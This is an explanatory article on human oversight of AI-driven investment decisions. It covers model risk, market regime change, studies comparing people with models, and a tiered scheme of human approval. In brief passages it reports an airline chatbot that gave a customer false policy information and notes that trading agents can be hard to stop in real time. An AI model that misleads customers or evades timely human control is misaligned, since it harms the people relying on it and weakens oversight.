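# Human oversight of AI investment decisions: safeguards, retraining and validation when markets change

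## Investment models, human oversight and regime change

An investment model is any statistical, machine-learning or language-model system whose output leads to buying, selling or sizing a position. Some models only forecast returns and leave the rest to a portfolio manager, while others make the decision and place the order. Human oversight means testing such a system before use, limiting it, monitoring it, overruling it and deciding when to replace it. This is difficult largely because models are built from past data, and markets sometimes start to behave differently.

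### From data to trade

The calculations in later sections use an invented stock fund, called the example fund. It manages $200 million and relies on a machine-learning model to choose shares. The following example of one of its decisions is also invented.

On Monday evening the fund's software collects the day's prices and company reports. For a retailer whose profits beat analysts' expectations by 10%, the model forecasts a return 1% above the market's over the next month. A second program, the portfolio optimiser, weighs this forecast against those for other stocks, the risk of each stock and the cost of trading. It raises the holding in the retailer from 1% of the fund ($2 million) to 1.5% ($3 million). The increase becomes an order for 20,000 shares at about $50 each. On Tuesday an execution algorithm, which splits large orders to reduce their effect on the price, buys the shares in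 small lots at an average of $50.05. The extra five cents a share costs the fund $1,000.

A person can step in at every stage. An analyst can correct the data, for instance when a feed records a two-for-one share split as a 50% fall in price. A portfolio manager can discount the forecast because of something the model has no input for, such as a lawsuit that became public that afternoon. She can also cap the position at, say, 1.2% of the fund. A trader can approve, shrink or cancel the order. Once execution begins, he can stop the remaining lots, but the fund already owns the shares it bought in earlier lots and must pay trading costs again to sell them.

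Interventions near the start of the chain have wider effects. Correcting a data feed may alter hundreds of forecasts, while cancelling an order alters one position. Early interventions are also harder to judge, because nobody can yet see which trades will follow from them.

### Kinds of system, and a human in or on the loop

A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions a programmer wrote, such as "buy one twentieth of the order every fifteen minutes", and behaves the same way until somebody edits them. Fixed rules can still do damage in unusual markets. Portfolio insurance, a 1980s strategy, sold stock-index futures by formula as prices fell. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and others blamed this kind of program trading for causing or worsening the 1987 crash, although how much it contributed is still disputed.

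A periodically refitted machine-learning model estimates the link between profits and returns from past data instead of using a rule that someone wrote down. The example fund refits its model every month as newer data arrive. Each refit can change how the fund trades even though no one has decided on a new strategy.

Language models that assist analysts produce text, such as a summary of a company report, a list of risks or a draft recommendation. A person still has to turn that text into a position, so a false statement in it does harm only if the analyst relies on it. An AI agent, a language-model system that plans steps and uses tools, can remove that human step if its tools let it place orders. A firm can combine these systems, for example by using a language model to read the news, a refitted model to forecast returns and a fixed rule to execute the orders.

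Private investors can already use AI agents that trade. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that the US brokerage Robinhood opened agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. A customer can type "Buy $200 of Ford stock", or set a standing task that checks the market each morning and trades when certain conditions hold. The agent has its own account, and the customer can limit how much it trades at a time and choose to have it ask for confirmation before each transaction.

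With that setting on, there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. With it off, there is at most a human on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Robinhood's earlier version for technical users, released in May 2026, allowed the second arrangement. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, those customers are notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. A person on the loop has to monitor the agent and stop it when necessary, but Robinhood's own risk disclosure warns that agent-driven strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

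The number of decisions also matters. Roberts reports more than 150,000 agent accounts from the earlier version and nearly 30 million agent transactions a day on the platform. If both figures cover the same accounts and every transaction is a trade, each account averages about 200 trades a day. Few customers would read that many notifications, let alone approve each trade. Professional firms have the same problem when they choose which decisions need a person's approval.

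### Return, volatility, Sharpe ratio and drawdown

Return is the change in an investment's value over a period, as a percentage of its value at the start. If a fund returns 16%, 16%, −4% and −4% in four successive years, its average yearly return is 6%.

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely they scatter around their average. Each year's return is 10 percentage points from the average, so the volatility is 10%. The Sharpe ratio, stated per year, is the average return above cash divided by volatility. If cash paid 2%, the fund's Sharpe ratio is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4.

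Drawdown is the fall in a portfolio's value from its highest point so far. The fund grows to $134.56 after two years and then shrinks to $124.01, a drawdown of 7.8%. If the good and bad years had alternated, it would have ended at the same $124.01 with the same Sharpe ratio, but its largest drawdown would have been 4%. The Sharpe ratio doesn't depend on the order of gains and losses, but that order matters to investors because they tend to withdraw their money during a long run of losses.

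The example fund has these parameters:

| Parameter | Value | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $200 million | A 10% drawdown from this level loses $20 million, and recovery then takes a gain of 11.1% |
| Annual volatility | 10% | About $20 million a year, or 2.9% ($5.8 million) a month |
| Claimed Sharpe ratio | 1.0 | An average of 10% a year above cash, or $20 million |
| Orders | 400 a week | About 80 each trading day |
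| Retraining | Monthly | Twelve model versions a year, each behind some 1,700 orders |

The monthly volatility is the annual figure divided by the square root of 12, which assumes that each month's return is independent of the previous month's.

A few months of trading can neither confirm nor refute the Sharpe ratio that a model's developers claim for it. If a model has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and its returns follow a bell curve, the fund will still do worse than cash in about 39% of months and 16% of years. With a model that has no skill and a true Sharpe ratio of zero, it would do worse than cash in 50% of months. A supervisor who sees one bad month has therefore learned very little about which of the two models the fund owns.

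### Model risk

Model risk is the risk of loss from a wrong model or from misusing a sound one. In 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* to replace guidance from 2011. The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, including those from decisions based on model output. It adds that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misapply it.

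The example fund would have a wrong model if a programming error made the software treat quarterly profits as annual ones. It would be misusing a sound model if a manager applied one fitted to large US companies to very small ones, whose shares cost far more to trade. A programmer can fix the first fault, but the second requires a rule about where the model may be used.

A fault in a model does more damage when more depends on its output. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators therefore consider a model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how far business decisions rely on it, as well as its inherent risk, which grows with its complexity and the number of its assumptions. They also ask banks to consider models in aggregate, because models that share data or assumptions can fail together. In the example fund, a single model directs all $200 million, so its exposure is about as high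 as it can be.

An investment firm can borrow these ideas, but the guidance is written for banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets, and sets no enforceable standards. Its definition of a model leaves out simple rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", and for which they refer banks to their general risk management. It covers the kind of model that the example fund refits monthly, but not an AI agent with access to a trading account.

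### Regime change: stocks and bonds in 2022

A model can also go wrong without any change to its code or how it is used. A regime is a period in which the relations between market variables stay roughly stable. A regime change is a shift in those relations large enough to make a model fitted to the earlier period unreliable.

The relation between US stocks and government bonds is a simple case. For about two decades, investors held bonds partly because they tended to rise when stocks fell. In 2008, stocks lost 36.55% and ten-year Treasury bonds gained 20.10%, according to NYU Stern's *Annual Returns on Stock, T.Bonds and T.Bills*. A portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds would have lost 13.9%. In 2022, stocks lost 18.01% and bonds lost 17.83%, according to Damodaran (2023) in *Data Update 3 for 2023*. Stocks lost about half as much as in 2008, but the same 60/40 portfolio would have lost more,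 17.9%. No other year from 1928 to 2022 had losses of more than 10% in both stocks and bonds.

The shift appears in the correlation of daily returns, which runs from −1 for perfectly opposite movements to +1 for perfectly matching ones. Šikić (2025), in *The Breakdown of the Classic Portfolio Hedge*, compared the daily returns of an S&P 500 fund with those of a fund holding long-dated Treasury bonds. Their correlation was negative in every year from 2007 to 2021 and positive in 2022 and 2023. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) uses a broader bond index and a moving window of 126 trading days, about half a year. Its correlation averaged about −0.11 between 2003 and 2026 and peaked at +0.52 in the 2022 episode.

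The usual explanation is that the relationship between stocks and bonds depends on the kind of shock that hits the economy. When growth weakens, company profits fall and investors move into bonds, so stocks fall while bonds rise. When inflation surges, interest rates rise, which reduces the value of both.

A risk model that still relied on the old correlation would have understated the danger. Assume that stocks have a volatility of 16% and bonds 8%. The volatility of the 60/40 portfolio is then the square root of

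(0.6 × 16)² + (0.4 × 8)² + 2 × ρ × (0.6 × 16) × (0.4 × 8),

where ρ is the correlation. At −0.11 the result is 9.8%; at +0.52 it is 11.6%. Risk has risen by nearly a fifth although the portfolio holds exactly what it held before. Funds that borrow to invest are more exposed still. Adrian, Kramer and Malik (2026), in *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, warn that funds which set their borrowing by the historical relation may have to sell in a hurry when both assets fall.

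The way stocks and bonds moved together in 2022 looks less unusual in longer records. *A Changing Stock Bond Correlation* recounts that they also moved together in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, so the negative correlation was itself a regime. Data beginning in 2000 would have given a model almost no evidence that this regime could end.

Even with hindsight, researchers disagree on when bonds stopped cushioning stock-market losses. Adrian and colleagues put the turning point around the end of 2019. In Šikić's data, bonds still cushioned the crash of early 2020, and the break came between late 2021 and 2022. The two analyses do not measure quite the same thing, which may explain some of the gap. Recognising the change as it happened, with less data than either study had, was harder.

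### Changed inputs, changed relations and crowding

The example fund's model has learned that when a company's profits beat expectations by 10%, its stock tends to return 1% more than the market over the following month. This pattern can fail in three ways.

The inputs to a model may change. After an economic shutdown, for example, a company might beat profit expectations by 60%, far outside anything in the training data. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025) defines it as a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs (here, profit surprises), while P(Y | X), the distribution of outcomes for given inputs (here, the returns that follow), stays the same. The market may respond to profits as it did before, but the model has to extrapolate to predict the return.

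The relation itself, P(Y | X), may change, which the same paper calls concept drift. Suppose investors start to take strong profits as a sign that interest rates will rise. A 10% surprise, which is an ordinary input, might now precede a return 0.5% below the market's. Checking the inputs would reveal nothing unusual, and the fault would show only as returns came in.

Both changes can happen at once. In 2022 the ten-year Treasury rate rose from 1.51% to 3.88%, which Damodaran describes as a historically high increase, while the link between stock and bond returns reversed. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) gives each change its own term in a mathematical bound on a model's prediction error. One term measures how far the best possible forecasting rule for a past period is from today's. The other measures how much a model's average squared deviation from that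 past rule can differ between past and present inputs. Both terms are zero when the two periods have the same distribution, and either one can make old data misleading.

Finally, other traders may copy the strategy until it is no longer profitable, which is known as crowding. If rival funds buy within minutes of a profit report, the retailer's share price may rise by 0.9% before the example fund's order reaches the market. The fund then gains only 0.1% instead of the expected 1%, and loses money after a trading cost of 0.2%. Crowding can also make exits dangerous, because funds with the same holdings may all try to sell at once. Roberts raises a similar possibility, though only as a hypothetical, for retail trading agents that move into or out of an asset together.

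Crowding and an ordinary change in the relation look alike in the fund's own results, because in both cases its forecasts stop earning money. The timing of price movements helps to tell them apart. If strong profits still lift the share price by 1% but most of the rise now comes before the fund can buy, competitors are probably trading on the same information. Refitting the model on newer data would then make it predict a smaller gain, but would not restore the fund's old profit.

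## Should AI aid or replace the human decision-maker?

A model aids the portfolio manager if it only forecasts returns, and replaces her if the fund automatically trades on the model's proposals. The example fund could run either way. Much of the dispute is about the end of a market regime, when the model is least reliable and the manager is under the most pressure.

### The case for aiding

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the data, so the formula has no input for them, but a person sees at once that the man is unlikely to go. The investment equivalent is a lawsuit that the example fund's model has no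 input for.

The same argument applies to whole markets as well as single facts. In March 2020 an analyst who had never seen a lockdown could still work out that airlines would lose their passengers, but a model fitted to the previous twenty years had no comparable event to learn from. CFA Institute's *AI in Investment Management* (2025), a blog post from the professional body for investment analysts, argues that reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps) fail more often as market problems become less structured, so people need to interpret those problems. It also warns that analysts who rely on AI to think for them may lose the skills they need to check it.

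The post is a September 2025 opinion piece, and newer models have since replaced the ones it describes. Language models also weaken Meehl's example, because a system that processes news can detect the lawsuit as quickly as the manager can. The manager then has an advantage only if she knows something nobody has written down, such as what she noticed on a visit to the company, or reasons better about the facts available to both.

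A third argument is that clients and courts need someone answerable for a loss. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, recount a case from outside investing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt $812.02.

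The ruling supports the argument only in part. It held the company responsible for what its software told a customer, but it did not require an employee to approve each answer. By the same reasoning, a fund that automated all its orders would still be responsible for them. That gives the fund a reason to control its model, but human approval of each trade is only one way to do that.

### The case for replacing

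Meehl's book is mostly an argument for formulas. He reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with statistical rules on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend, and in nearly all of them the rule did at least as well. One reason is that experts may judge the same case differently on different days. Another is that they make too many exceptions. Almost every case has some unusual detail that seems to justify one, and most of those details turn out not to matter.

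In a fund, such exceptions take the form of overrides, in which a person cancels, changes or replaces what the model proposes. James Simons, the mathematician who founded the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies, said publicly that his firm never overrode its computer. A technical justification for such a rule is that a backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have performed on past data, tests the model without interventions. If a manager starts to drop trades she dislikes, the fund is therefore following an untested strategy.

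Even Renaissance seems to have made exceptions to its rule against overrides. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), describes Simons ordering his staff to cut positions in August 2007. Aldridge and Krawciw recount that forced selling by one or more large quantitative funds that month spread losses to others with similar holdings. A strict rule against overrides is much harder to keep when the fund's survival is at stake than when a manager doubts a single trade.

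People may also panic or cling to a losing position. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that in a fund run by human judgement, a limit on borrowing depends on someone choosing to respect it at the moment when people are least reliable. Software can enforce the same limit without deliberation and, they add, has no emotional attachment to its own investment thesis.

Aldridge and Krawciw also set out objections to their own argument. Software will pursue a flawed objective as reliably as a sound one. Refitting a model changes it in ways nobody chose, whereas a risk committee can at least see from the size of a manager's positions that she is growing more confident. Automated funds that learn from similar data may also crowd into the same trades more than human managers do. Aldridge and Krawciw conclude that automation is safer only once a firm has built controls around it. In their informal LinkedIn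 poll, whose respondents selected themselves, 88% of finance professionals reported having no working governance framework for AI agents.

### Stock analysts and forecasting models

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, tested people, a model and a combination of the two on the same investment task. They collected 948,054 twelve-month share price predictions that professional analysts had made for 6,190 firms. They trained a model on company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of company disclosures, all updated to just before each analyst's prediction. They did not give the model any of the analysts' predictions.

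In the January 2022 draft, the model beat the analysts in 55.9% of cases between 2001 and 2018. The figure is 54.5% in the version published in 2024, according to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect. The lead is narrow, but a simulated portfolio in the draft earned between 0.75% and 1.14% a month beyond what five common risk factors explain. It bought shares for which the model's forecasts were more optimistic than the analysts' and bet against those for which they were less optimistic.

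Much of the analysts' deficit came from predictable bias. When Cao and colleagues used machine learning to estimate and remove each bias, the analysts' share of wins rose from 44.2% to 48.2%, closing about 69% of the gap to 50%. A firm could therefore get a good part of the model's advantage by correcting its analysts' forecasts statistically.

The analysts did better on small and rarely traded firms, and on firms whose value lay in intangible assets such as brands or patents. They also did better when a firm was in financial distress or its industry was changing quickly. Maryland Smith Research (2024), a publication of the business school where Cao works, gives the pandemic and the financial crisis as examples of such conditions. The model did better when there was a lot of public information to process. This pattern fits the claim that people cope better with unfamiliar situations, although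 financial distress at a firm is much more common than a new regime.

The researchers combined the two by adding the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs. The combination beat the model alone in 55.8% of cases in the draft and 54.8% in the published version. It helped more by avoiding extreme errors, which the researchers defined as errors larger than 90% of the analysts' errors on the same firm in the previous three years. The combination avoided 76.3% of the analysts' extreme errors and 32.2% of the model's in the draft, and about 90% and 40% in the published version. Avoiding extreme errors may matter more than average accuracy to a fund that could survive many small mistakes but not one very large one.

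However, the analysts in this test made their forecasts without seeing the model's, and the model set the weight of each forecast. Nobody overrode its decisions. The result is good evidence for using people as a source of information, but it doesn't show whether a manager with the final say would improve the trades.

A second test in the same draft comes closer to the case of a person using a machine's output. When data such as satellite images of shop car parks became available for some firms, the analysts who covered those firms improved relative to the researchers' model. The improvement was concentrated at brokerages that had hired AI staff. Because these analysts had access to the new data, the researchers inferred that they used it.

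These forecasts end in 2018, and the model used older methods such as decision trees and small neural networks. Current language models can extract much more from an earnings call or a news report, so the analysts' lead in forecasting for firms with intangible assets may have shrunk.

A newer study by Didisheim and colleagues (2026) suggests that the choice of language model matters a great deal. Aldridge and Krawciw describe its trading strategy, which uses a language model to turn news articles into numbers and is refitted every month. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 from 1996 to 2022. The ratio was 1.5 with a small language model of 110 million parameters and 4.1 with one of 405 billion parameters.

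Those figures come from simulated trading and include no human comparison. The largest model, Llama 3, came out in 2024, so its training text may have included accounts of how the events in the news turned out. Even in simulation, the strategy's five-year Sharpe ratio fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018. Didisheim and colleagues attribute the decline to more asset managers using language models.

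### Experiments on human-AI teams

A much larger body of research, mostly outside finance, measures what happens when a person makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person decided after seeing the AI's output.

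The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Teams beat both when the person was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

The review discusses two tasks that show the difference. In both, participants used the same interface and the AI was 73% accurate.

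| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also judge well when to trust the AI, while people who are poor at it reject good advice and accept bad advice. If this holds for investing, the managers who most need a model are the least able to improve on it.

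Most of these experiments predate current language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering only generative AI, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again performed better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The papers hardly overlap with those in the earlier review, so the same pattern has now appeared with two generations of technology. Many of the models studied will be older than those on sale in late 2026, because the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish.

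The second result is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied widely between experiments in both reviews, so the averages are a weak guide to what any one firm would see.

Picking shares resembles the decision tasks in these reviews, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. The 2024 review found that teamwork reduced performance on such tasks (g = −0.27), and in the 2026 update the AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on them. A fund whose model forecasts better than its manager should therefore expect somewhat worse results on ordinary trades if she has the final say. Most of the experiments measure average performance over routine cases, so they are less informative about exceptional trades. A person who prevented one disaster in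 a thousand decisions would barely change the average.

Dividing the work between the person and the AI may do better than having both decide everything. In the 2026 update, teams that split a task this way performed better than other teams. This is a correlation across studies, and the earlier review found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, with an inconclusive result.

### Systematic and discretionary funds

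Hedge funds offer a comparison with real money. Systematic funds trade by rules with little or no daily human intervention, while in discretionary funds people choose the trades. Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. machine*, compared the two kinds over 1996 to 2014. They report that some large investors avoid systematic funds altogether, possibly because of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs well, but they found nothing in the funds' results to justify avoiding them.

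The 2016 working paper covered 9,137 funds. LeCompte, in *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?*, reports its figures for yearly alpha after fees, which is the return left after removing the effect of common market risks. Among macro funds, which trade currencies, bonds and commodities as well as shares, alpha was 4.9% for systematic funds and 1.6% for discretionary ones. Among stock funds, it was 1.1% for systematic funds and 1.2% for discretionary ones. On the example fund's $200 million, that 0.1-percentage-point gap is worth $200,000 a year, far too little to settle the question for a stock fund.

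Harvey has advised Man Group, an asset manager that sells systematic funds, since 2005, and Rattray worked there, so both had an interest in the result. The comparison also sets some people's rules against other people's judgement, so it cannot show whether a given systematic fund would have done better or worse if its managers had intervened.

Joel Greenblatt, an American fund manager and Columbia professor, had data more directly relevant to that question. His firm sold accounts based on a formula that ranks companies by their earnings relative to price and their return on capital. Greenblatt (2012) explains in *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market* that clients could choose between two types of account. In a professionally managed account, the firm followed the formula for them. In a self-managed account, they made some of their own choices among the top-ranked shares.

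Over two years the professionally managed accounts, which followed the formula, gained 84.1% and the self-managed ones 59.4%, according to GuruFocus' *Joel Greenblatt* (2012). The S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 62.7%. Clients who managed their own accounts started from the same list of shares but did worse, partly because they avoided many of the shares that later rose most.

Clients chose which kind of account to open, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Greenblatt also had an interest in the result because he was selling the formula. The period favoured the kind of shares the formula picked. LeCompte found that from May 2009 to June 2011 the professionally managed accounts did not materially beat two ordinary index funds, one of small companies and one that held the S&P 500's members in equal amounts.

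A master's thesis by Kreft at Erasmus University Rotterdam found that the formula earned alpha until about 2010 but none from then until 2021. Clients who interfered with it in 2009 and 2010 lost money by doing so, but those who followed it for the next decade were using a rule that no longer beat the market.

### The collapse of Situational Awareness

People, not a trading model, chose the positions of the hedge fund Situational Awareness, on the thesis that progress in AI would require ever more chips, data centres and power. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was a former OpenAI researcher who had never managed money before. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, the fund peaked at $45 billion in assets with eight employees, four of whom worked on investments. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness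 unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B* gives $20 to $24 billion before the collapse, which may refer to a later date.

On 24 July 2026 the fund told investors that it had returned 439% in the first half of the year and asked them for new money by 1 August. Borrowing had magnified the gains. According to press accounts that Aldridge and Krawciw cite, leverage on its publicly traded holdings reached four times. With four dollars of positions for each dollar of capital, a 10% loss on the positions takes 40% of the capital.

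AI shares had already begun to fall. Several of the fund's disclosed holdings, including CoreWeave, SanDisk and Micron, dropped by more than 35% in July. The fund's bets against software companies such as Adobe also lost money. Its banks made margin calls, which are demands for more cash or collateral when positions bought with borrowed money lose value. By the end of the month the fund had sold nearly all its publicly traded shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, at a discount. Some of those shares recovered soon afterwards.

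The fund lost 67% in July, according to Financial Express' *Very expensive scars*, but it did not close. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports that it was still up 88.5% for the year to September. The fund could lose 65% in the third quarter and still be up for the year because a 439% gain turns $1 into $5.39, and a 65% loss then leaves $1.89. An investor who joined at the end of June had 35 cents left of each dollar by the end of September.

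This fund had every safeguard that the case for using AI as an aid relies on. People understood the thesis behind each position, could consider facts absent from any data set and could sell at any time. Aschenbrenner was personally accountable, and he told investors that he took full responsibility. He also said that the fund had tried to stay within its risk limits, but that falling prices and a lack of buyers had made this increasingly difficult.

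The collapse is a single, extreme case, so it cannot show that people manage money worse than models do. An automated fund with the same borrowing would have faced the same margin calls, and a model refitted on data from early 2026 might well have favoured the same shares. The case does show that keeping people in charge is not enough to protect a fund. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that the fund needed a schedule for reducing its borrowing, agreed before the crisis by someone other than the portfolio manager. Such a schedule would work equally well whether people or software ran the fund.

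### When a person's forecast improves on the model's

In a simple case, we can calculate whether a person adds value. Suppose the example fund's model makes forecasts that have a correlation of 0.05 with later returns, and the manager's forecasts have a correlation of 0.03. Correlations this low are normal in investing because most of any share's movement is unpredictable. The manager is the worse forecaster, but she may still be useful if she is right about different shares.

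Write *m* for the model's correlation with returns, *p* for the person's, and ρ for the correlation between the two sets of forecasts. If both sets are scaled to vary by the same amount, the best weighted average of them has a correlation with returns of

√[(m² + p² − 2ρmp) / (1 − ρ²)].

An equal average has a correlation of (m + p) / √[2(1 + ρ)].

If the two sets of forecasts are unrelated, ρ is zero and the best average reaches √(0.0025 + 0.0009), or about 0.058. If ρ is 0.6, it reaches √(0.0016 / 0.64), or 0.05, the same as the model alone.

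| Correlation between the forecasts | Best weight on the person | Result with best weights | Result with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0.050 | 0.045 |

The person's forecast should get a positive weight only if *p* is greater than ρ × *m*. At a correlation of 0.6, the two are equal, because 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. A manager who copied the model's forecasts and added random errors could produce exactly these figures, so her apparent skill may come entirely from the model. In that case, equal averaging does harm because it gives half the weight to a noisy copy. With these two levels of skill, equal averaging beats the model alone only if the correlation between the forecasts is below 0.28.

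A rule of thumb called the fundamental law of active management lets us convert these results into money. It estimates a fund's Sharpe ratio as the correlation between forecasts and returns, multiplied by the square root of the number of independent bets a year. The example fund places about 20,800 orders a year, but many are parts of the same bet. If they amount to 400 independent bets, the model's Sharpe ratio is 0.05 × 20 = 1.0, as claimed. Optimally combining the model's forecasts with those of an unrelated forecaster would raise the ratio to about 1.17 and add about $3.3 million a year to the expected $20 million. Averaging the two sets of forecasts equally when their correlation is 0.6 would lower the ratio to about 0.89 and cost about $2.1 million a year.

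The fund will struggle to measure its manager's skill. If her forecasts have a correlation of 0.03 with returns, the fund needs about 4,400 of them, all independent, to distinguish that from zero with the usual statistical confidence. That would take eleven years at 400 a year. The fund can find out much sooner whether her forecasts repeat the model's, because that comparison doesn't involve returns. About a hundred pairs of forecasts are enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.6 from zero. The manager has to record her forecast before she sees the model's, or she may drift towards it. The analysts in the study by Cao and colleagues met this condition, which may be one reason their forecasts added something.

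The calculation also changes if the model fails. Suppose a regime change cuts the model's correlation with returns to 0.01 while the manager's stays at 0.03 and their forecasts still correlate at 0.6. Equal averaging then gives a correlation of about 0.022, more than twice the model's own. Including the manager's forecast lowers the correlation by 0.005 in normal times and raises it by 0.012 after the break, so equal averaging improves it on average only if the model is broken more than about 30% of the time. That is a high threshold, and it assumes that the regime change doesn't impair her judgement. The fund would do better to give her little weight in normal times and more once the model has failed, if someone can recognise the failure soon enough.

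## Choosing which decisions a person must approve

The example fund's model forecasts better than its manager, so making her approve every trade would take up her time and might lower returns. She is more useful where a mistake could lose the fund a lot of money, or where the model's training data did not cover the situation. To find those decisions, the fund can list every decision its models influence, rank them and choose how much human control each one needs.

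### Listing and ranking the decisions

Banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing, according to the Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A good inventory holds enough information to judge the risk of each model alone and of all of them together. The example fund's inventory would list the forecasting model, the portfolio optimiser, the execution algorithm and a language model that summarises company reports.

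The fund should also list decisions, because one model can influence decisions of very different importance. The forecasting model leads to hundreds of small orders a week. Once a month, someone must decide whether to let a refitted version direct all $200 million. The fund can rank these decisions by possible loss, reversibility, speed and novelty.

Possible loss means what the fund could plausibly lose in a bad case, which may be far more than it loses on average. The $1 million order for the retailer's shares would lose $300,000, or 0.15% of the fund, if the price fell 30% overnight. A new model version puts much more at risk because it affects the whole portfolio, for which one month of ordinary volatility is $5.8 million. A faulty version could lose more than that.

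How reversible a decision is depends on how much it costs and how long it takes to undo. The fund paid $1,000 in trading costs to buy the retailer's shares. Selling them would cost about the same, plus any loss from a fall in the price. A $1 million holding in a small company is harder to undo. If investors trade only $500,000 of the company's shares a day and the fund limits its sales to a fifth of that, selling the holding takes ten trading days.

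Speed concerns how long a decision can wait. If the retailer's expected 1% gain arrives evenly over 21 trading days, waiting a day costs about $480 on the $1 million order, so a person has time to review it. If rival funds react within minutes, the same delay could cost most of the gain. An execution algorithm picks the size and timing of each lot within seconds, which leaves no time for a person to approve each one.

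Novelty is how much the current situation differs from those in which the fund tested the model. A 60% profit surprise is novel, and so is an order for a company that listed last week. The fund should measure novelty from the inputs, for instance by checking whether they fall outside the range of the training data. The model's own confidence estimate is less reliable, because it can be high even when the model is wrong about cases unlike any it was trained on.

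Applying these four criteria in order is safer than adding up their scores, because a decision that could ruin the fund might still get a low total. The fund should first use possible loss and reversibility to determine whether a person should approve the decision, then use speed to determine whether there is time for approval. If the decision is novel, it then moves one level towards human control. If a decision needs approval but cannot wait for it, the fund should reduce what the system may do, for example by lowering the maximum order size, until the fund could afford a mistake. If it can't do that, it should not make that kind of trade.

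The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, uses similar criteria in a framework for its examiners dated 4 November 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), they include the consequences and reversibility of an action, the system's autonomy and permissions, the sensitivity of its data and whether anyone can trace its outputs. The OCC reasons that a simple agent with permission to start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

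The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. Real-time credit decisions are in the top tier and messages that agents send to customers are in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). An agent that placed orders for a whole portfolio would presumably rank near the top. Examiners can count autonomy as a risk because they assess systems that banks already use. A fund that is still deciding how much autonomy to allow has to start from the other criteria, because using autonomy to make that decision would be circular.

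### Four levels of human control

The lowest level of delegation is advice only, in which the system supplies information and a person decides and acts. With approval before action, or a human in the loop, the system prepares an action, such as an order, and a person must release it. With supervised action, or a human on the loop, the system acts at once while a person watches and can stop it. With autonomous action within limits, software enforces hard limits that neither the model nor its user can exceed, and a person checks the results later, perhaps at the end of the day.

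The example fund might assign its decisions as follows. The order figures assume that the week's 40 largest or most unusual orders average $500,000 and the other 360 average about $56,000.

| Decision | Possible loss | Time available | Level of control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a company report | None until an analyst relies on it | Hours | Advice only | Head of research |
| Raising the fund's borrowing limit | The whole fund | Days | Advice only | Risk officer |
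| Releasing a refitted model | $5.8 million in a month of ordinary volatility | Days | Approval before action | Chief investment officer |
| Placing one of the 40 selected orders | $150,000 if the share falls 30% | Hours | Approval before action | Portfolio manager |
| Splitting an order into lots | A few thousand dollars | Seconds | Supervised action | Head trader |
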